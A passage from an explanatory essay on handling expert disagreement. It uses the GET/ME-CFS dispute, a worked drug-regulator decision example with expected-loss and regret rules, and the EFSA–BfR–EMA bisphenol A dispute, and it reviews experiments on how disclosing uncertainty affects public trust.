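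Patients' organisations ran many of these surveys, and people whom GET has hurt have more reason to join one and to answer. In PACE, only 16 per cent of patients belonged to an ME group when they enrolled. Suppose GET makes 10 in 100 people worse. Those people would have to be nine times as likely as everyone else to answer a survey for 50 per cent of respondents to report that they got worse, and about 26 times as likely for 74 per cent to do so. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap, but it would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

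The surveys also had no comparison group. ME/CFS fluctuates, and some patients in PACE got much worse with medical care alone. Patients who correctly report feeling worse can still be mistaken about the cause, like the people who felt ill on placebo statins. But trials select people too, because someone who already fears exercise is unlikely to volunteer for a trial that may assign them to it.

A better survey would contact everyone a set of clinics had referred for GET, including those who stopped attending, and compare them with similar patients still on the waiting list. *What Primary Care Practitioners Need to Know about the New NICE Guideline* notes that there is no central register of harms to these patients, so routine records can't replace such a survey.

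### Whether both sides meant the same therapy

NICE defined graded exercise therapy (GET) as "fixed incremental increases" in activity. White and colleagues reply that no trial used fixed increments, because therapists negotiated each step and patients moved on only when they felt able. Barry and colleagues dispute this, citing the PACE trial's manual for therapists, which suggests increasing the duration of exercise by 20 per cent. The manual also advises patients to stay at the same level if their symptoms flare up, and tells them that "hurt does not equal harm". Vink and Partyka-Vink (2025) also argue that the manual shows the increments were fixed.

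These descriptions are compatible. The size of a step could be fixed in advance while its timing depended on how the patient felt. The guideline also rules out programmes based on the theory that lack of fitness keeps patients ill. PACE's version of GET was based on that theory, so the guideline would exclude it even if the critics were right about increments.

It is less clear what treatment the survey respondents had received. PACE's therapists had special training and monthly supervision, whereas a physiotherapist may simply have told a survey respondent to do more each week. The critics themselves agree that just telling patients to exercise more may make them worse. If most of the harm came from such advice, the surveys are weak evidence about GET as PACE delivered it, but they are still relevant to what a health service can expect when hundreds of clinics offer it. At the round table,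 some people said clinics no longer used fixed increments, and others said they still saw patients whom this approach had hurt. Recordings of ordinary sessions could show whether clinics still use fixed increments.

### Which patients the trials included

Patients entering the PACE trial had to have fatigue as their main symptom, but they did not have to have post-exertional malaise. If exercise helps people with other kinds of fatigue and harms those with post-exertional malaise, the average result could hide the harm. Barry and colleagues cite a study in which 85 per cent of the people who met PACE's entry criteria were healthy people with mild fatigue. That figure can't be applied to PACE itself, because its patients came from specialist clinics and had to be substantially disabled.

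About half the patients in PACE met a definition of ME that requires fatigue after exertion, and GET had similar benefits for them. The critics mention another trial that did require post-exertional malaise and found that guided exercise at home reduced fatigue. But Salisbury, Saunders and Edwards note in *Shortcomings in the commentary by White et al.* that researchers and clinicians now use the newer definitions, which make post-exertional malaise essential. Fatigue after exertion may also be a looser requirement than post-exertional malaise as those definitions describe it.

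A trial could answer this question too, if it recruited patients by a current definition and reported benefits and harms separately by severity. PACE can't show whether GET is safe for the most severely ill, because it excluded anyone who couldn't get to a hospital.

### How much risk is acceptable

Even perfect data would not resolve all of the disagreement. Taken at face value, PACE's figures mean that GET gives 16 more patients in 100 a useful improvement. Someone who thinks leaving one patient housebound is as bad as ten such improvements are good would reject GET if it left more than 1.6 patients in 100 housebound. Someone who thinks it is only four times as bad would accept up to 4 in 100. A trial would need well over 1,000 patients in each group to reliably detect an increase of 1.6 in 100, and PACE had about 160. A trial that large could estimate the risk, but it couldn't show which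 of these two people had weighed it correctly.

The two sides also disagree about what to do when the evidence is weak. NICE recommended energy management, which resembles pacing, mainly on the basis of the committee's experience. White and colleagues call this inconsistent, since the committee had marked down the trials of GET and the only large test of pacing found no benefit. Barry and colleagues concede the lack of evidence but say that energy management, unlike GET, shows no signal of harm. Their position makes sense if avoiding harm from treatment is the priority. The critics give more weight to the people who might have recovered with GET and will now stay ill. Patients would not know to report this harm in a survey.

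## Deciding and reporting when disagreement remains

In 2021, NICE had to advise clinics on exercise therapy although the experts still disagreed. The drug regulator faces the same problem, because the toxicologist puts the chance of serious liver damage at 2 per cent and the liver specialist puts it at 50 per cent. She can withdraw the drug or leave it on sale, and it stays on sale while she waits for them to agree.

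### Whether to combine the estimates

David Keith argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments* (1996) that analysts should rarely merge judgements that differ this much. One reason is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true. If nine out of ten toxicologists think the body clears the drug in time, that doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance they are right, because the organisers could have changed the ratio by inviting different people.

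Keith also argues that analysts can average parameters but not models. If two laboratories measure how fast the liver clears a drug, an analyst can average their results. But there is no halfway point between the toxicologist's theory that the body clears the drug in time and the specialist's theory that a by-product builds up in the liver. The analyst can still average the two theories' predictions, but she needs to know how likely each theory is, and she can't learn that by counting experts.

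Keith calls combining expert judgments "difficult" when plausible methods lead to different conclusions. He takes this as a warning to change the analysis, not to look for a better formula. He thinks climate analysts run into the problem because they write as if for a benevolent world dictator who needs a single cost-benefit answer, when many governments in different situations make the actual decisions.

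In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) also warns that asking experts for probabilities should not be a cheap substitute for research, and recommends it only when the best available research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. The paper discusses when combining experts' judgments makes sense.

One reply to Keith is that someone who has to act will combine the views anyway, only less openly. If the regulator, whose threshold is 20 per cent, reads both experts' reports and withdraws the drug, she is acting as if she had given the specialist at least 37.5 per cent of the weight. Nobody can challenge that weight unless she writes it down. But Roussos argues that every pooling method relies on value judgements, which are hidden in the choice of the rule for scoring the experts. It therefore makes sense to keep the estimates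 separate for as long as possible, then combine them openly if the decision requires it.

### Does the disagreement change the decision?

The regulator can start by working out the best action under each expert's view. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, likewise suggests that it may be best to analyse the effects of differing judgements separately.

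Suppose that withdrawing the drug causes a loss of 1, whether or not it is harmful, and that leaving it on sale causes a loss of 5 if it is harmful and none if it is safe. If the probability that the drug is harmful is $p$, leaving it on sale has an expected loss of $5p$. This is greater than 1 when $p$ is above 20 per cent, which is her threshold.

| | Toxicologist (2%) | Geometric mean of odds (12.5%) | Plain average (26%) | Specialist (50%) |
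|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected cost of leaving the drug on sale** | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.30 | 2.50 |
| **Expected cost of withdrawing it** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Better action** | Leave | Leave | Withdraw | Withdraw |

If the experts had said 30 and 60 per cent, both figures would have favoured withdrawal and the regulator could have decided without resolving the disagreement. The same logic applies to how much effort to spend on the estimates. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* recommends a simple group discussion if that is enough to show the uncertainty is too small to affect the decision, and more formal methods if the uncertainty might affect it.

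In this case the experts' figures lead to opposite decisions, and so do the two ways of pooling them. The regulator's next step is to identify the disagreement responsible, which is whether the by-product builds up in the liver, and to find out what it would cost to settle it.

Suppose she gives each theory an even chance. Withdrawing the drug now means a loss of 1. If a study first showed her which theory was right, half the time she would leave the drug on sale, with an expected loss of 0.1, and half the time she would withdraw it, with a loss of 1. The average is 0.55, so the study is worth up to 0.45, minus any harm to patients while she waits. The European Union's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), lets the European Commission ask EFSA to commission studies to verify the evidence EFSA has used, in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results.

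### Choosing without an answer

If the study would take too long, the regulator can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. To do this she needs a single probability, so her choice depends on how she pools the estimates. If she still considers the two theories equally likely, she should use the plain average and withdraw the drug.

Alternatively, she can choose the action with the smallest maximum regret. An action's regret is how much greater its loss is than the best action's loss if a particular expert is right. If the toxicologist is right, withdrawing the drug causes a loss 0.9 greater than leaving it on sale. If the specialist is right, leaving it on sale causes a loss 1.5 greater than withdrawing it. Withdrawal has the smaller maximum regret, so she would choose it under this rule.

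This rule doesn't require weights, but the highest and lowest estimates decide the result. With these two actions, it favours withdrawal whenever the midpoint between those estimates is above 20 per cent. If nine experts said 2 per cent and one said 50, the plain average would be 6.8 per cent, which favours leaving the drug on sale, but the regret rule would favour withdrawal. This protects patients if the lone expert is right, but it lets one badly mistaken expert determine the outcome, so the regulator should check that expert's reasons first.

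Roussos prefers the confidence approach, which takes account of the stakes. Suppose the regulator is fairly confident that the probability of harm lies between 10 and 18 per cent, and very confident that it lies between 2 and 50. She can use the narrow range for a minor decision, but should use the wide range for a serious one. In one version, she judges each action by its highest expected loss within the range. For leaving the drug on sale, that is 0.9 on the narrow range, which is less than the loss from withdrawing it, but 2.5 on the wide range. She still has to decide how serious the decision is and how confident she needs to be.

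A reversible first step may make these choices unnecessary. Suppose the regulator could leave the drug on sale but require monthly blood tests, at a cost of 0.3. If the drug is harmful, the tests catch the damage early and reduce its cost from 5 to 1. The expected cost of testing is $0.3 + p$, which is lower than for either other action when the probability of harm is between 7.5 and 70 per cent. Both pooled estimates fall in that range, so the regulator would choose testing whichever it used. The specialist would also favour testing. The toxicologist would not, but if she is right, the expected cost of testing is only 0.22 higher than that of leaving the drug alone.

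Monitoring for harm works only if the tests detect the damage while it is still treatable. Temporary measures can become permanent because nobody reviews them. Under European Union food law, authorities may take provisional measures when they have identified a possible harm but the science remains uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them within a reasonable time.

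For the chatbot, a trial of Joan Mercer's extra question could be a first step of this kind, as long as clinicians monitored the results and the company removed the question if fewer people sought help.

### Who decides when only values differ

No fact about livers determines the losses of 1 and 5, so the two experts could agree on the probability and still reach opposite verdicts. The specialist's training helps him explain what liver failure does to people, but it gives him no special authority to decide how many patients should lose a useful drug to prevent one case.

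*Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) gives the example of a surgeon who recommends an operation for chronic pain. The operation will probably work, but for six months afterward the patient won't be able to travel to see their grandchildren. The surgeon knows more about the operation, but the patient can better judge whether it is worth it.

Watson applies the same distinction to a public decision. In 2021 Britain's vaccine advisers declined to recommend vaccinating all 12- to 15-year-olds against Covid-19, citing uncertainty about the vaccine's safety. A few days later the government approved it, because it also considered mental health and disruption to schools. Watson argues that the government wasn't overruling the advisers on medicine, because the two were answering different questions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did recommend the vaccine on medical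 grounds, and Watson treats its disagreement with the British advisers as a dispute over facts. But the two bodies may also have differed over how much uncertainty to accept in a vaccine for healthy children.

Technical experts can leave the value judgement to others by reporting the point at which the decision changes. By the specialist's estimate, withdrawing the liver drug is worthwhile if leaving a harmful drug on sale is more than twice as bad as withdrawal. By the toxicologist's estimate, it has to be more than 50 times as bad. Anyone who puts this ratio below 2 or above 50 can decide without knowing which expert is right.

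The choice should then go to someone who has the authority to make it and must answer for it to the people affected. That is usually the patient when the risk is theirs alone, and a public body when the risk falls on many people. EU food law separates risk assessment, which is scientific, from risk management, in which officials weigh the options and consult those affected. But the scientific part isn't always easy to separate from judgment, as the pathologists' different tumour counts in the dioxin study showed.

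### Publishing the split

The simplest way to report a disagreement is to show each expert's estimate. In 1995 Morgan and Keith published 16 climate scientists' estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They gave each scientist's probability distribution separately, so readers could see that one expected far less warming than the others and was very sure of it, which an average would have hidden.

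*Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions often vary more widely than consensus documents suggest. The experts in the study complained that the form had no "I don't know" option, so they had to choose "very low confidence". Organisers should offer both options, or readers may mistake an expert who knows nothing about the question for one who doubts the claim.

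Committees that must issue a single opinion can publish dissents alongside it. EFSA's scientific panels decide by majority, but EU law requires the panels to record minority opinions and EFSA to publish them. In a useful dissent, the minority explains which step of the argument it rejects and whether rejecting that step would change the decision.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. Computer Weekly reports that the authors acknowledge disagreement about how much AI will affect jobs. They also say AI progress could level off, slow down, continue steadily or speed up dramatically. This avoids a false consensus, but without probabilities, readers can't tell whether the experts thought levelling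 off was likely or barely possible. Morgan (2014) warns against describing uncertainty only in words.

Disagreements between official bodies need a different procedure, because neither body can outvote the other. Article 30 of the EU's food law requires EFSA to look out for conflicts with bodies that do similar work, share information with those bodies and try to resolve any conflict. If that fails, the two bodies must publish a joint report. The EU strengthened this procedure in late 2025, and since January 2026 the report has had to explain the contested issues, the uncertainties in the data and the reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method.

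### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers have used bisphenol A (BPA) for decades in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts pass into food. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lowered its tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without harm, from 4,000 to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected that figure and proposed 200.

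| | EFSA | BfR |
|---|---|---|
| **Tolerable daily intake, in nanograms per kilogram** | 0.2 | 200 |
| **Main evidence** | More of a type of immune cell, Th17, in mice | Lower sperm counts in rats |
| **People's estimated intake** | 100 to 1,000 times the limit | Around or below the limit |

The thousandfold gap between EFSA's and the BfR's limits for BPA matters for the decision, as the consultancy bibra points out. People of all ages consume far too much of it by EFSA's limit, but most are probably safe by the BfR's.

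The BfR gives several reasons for rejecting EFSA's limit. The mice with more Th17 cells showed no sign of illness, and a large rat study that tested for over 530 possible immune effects found no harm. The mice also lived in polycarbonate cages, which are made from BPA, so nobody knows how much they received. To convert the mouse dose into a human one, EFSA used a study that measured one or two animals at a time for only an hour after dosing.

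The BfR thinks the conversion alone makes EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low. A better study of how mice process BPA could settle that point fairly cheaply, but it probably wouldn't change the decision. Even a limit 100 times higher would be only 20 nanograms, and the intakes in the table, taken literally, range from 20 to 200. The decision depends mainly on whether the change in immune cells counts as harm.

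The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has to consider BPA because traces can leak from medicine packaging, disagreed with EFSA on the same point. Their 2023 joint report is a good example of how to report a disagreement. Both agencies accept that BPA raised the number of Th17 cells in mice, and both are willing in principle to base a limit on an early change in the body instead of an illness. But EMA wants direct evidence that the change leads to illness, while EFSA accepts a link if the evidence as a whole supports it. The agencies conclude that they can't agree on a limit because they have different purposes, methods and definitions of an adverse effect.

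A decision-maker would still need more than the joint report provides. The agencies don't name a study that would change either side's mind, and they don't calculate the limit that EFSA would have reached under the EMA's definition.

The BfR's figure is also disputed. *Evaluations by Regulatory bodies since the EFSA 2023 Opinion* (2025), a draft paper for Britain's Committee on Toxicity, describes a US Food and Drug Administration review of the two rat studies behind the BfR's limit. The agency considered two other studies, which had found no effect on sperm, to be stronger, and kept its existing position. On the other hand, *The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies over the 20,000-Fold Lowering* (2024) criticizes earlier assessments by EFSA and the US agency for relying on industry-funded studies.

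In December 2024 the European Commission banned BPA in most materials that touch food. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) allows exceptions where a ban would be costly or dangerous. For example, manufacturers may still use BPA in certain filters that remove bacteria and viruses from food, because no workable alternative exists. They had until July 2026 to stop selling most single-use packaging made with BPA, and have until January 2028 for cans of fruit, vegetables and fish.

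The ban may be reasonable even if EFSA is only possibly right, because many manufacturers had already begun to replace BPA. But the Commission acknowledges that some chemically similar replacements may be just as harmful. The regulation cites EFSA's opinion as its scientific basis but doesn't mention in any of its 24 introductory paragraphs that the BfR and the EMA disagreed. The joint reports were already public, but someone who read only the regulation wouldn't know that the Commission had chosen one side of a dispute, or why.

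### What disclosure does to trust

Officials may worry that admitting a disagreement will reduce the public's trust in them. Experiments suggest that the effect depends on how they express the uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while describing the uncertainty in words reduced it more.

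Reporting that experts disagree seems to do more damage than reporting a range. In a 2020 review of experiments on communicating scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that messages about scientists disagreeing tended to have negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects or none. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found in a 2014 American survey experiment that even modest scientific dissent lowered support for environmental policies.

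Support for a policy can fall without reducing trust in the people behind it. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine on Danes and Americans. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and didn't make people more willing to take the vaccine. The descriptions disclosed drawbacks rather than a dispute between experts, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the effects of reporting disagreement.

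Watson doubts that openness would reliably build trust, because people outside a field are poorly placed to judge experts' claims. He thinks the public should suspend judgement when experts in the same field contradict each other on the facts. His argument is philosophical rather than empirical, but it fits the experiments on dissent. None of these experiments tested what happens when an agency hides a disagreement and the public finds out later, which is the risk of staying silent.

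Published dissent can also help people who want to prevent action. Roussos notes that politicians sometimes emphasize uncertainty to justify delay, and that companies have exaggerated it to avoid regulation. A notice that gives only the experts' figures makes this easy. For the liver drug, the regulator could add that the experts disagree about whether a by-product builds up in the liver, and that she is requiring monthly blood tests because they cost little and would limit the damage if the specialist is right. She could also name the study that would settle the question and the date when she will review the decision.
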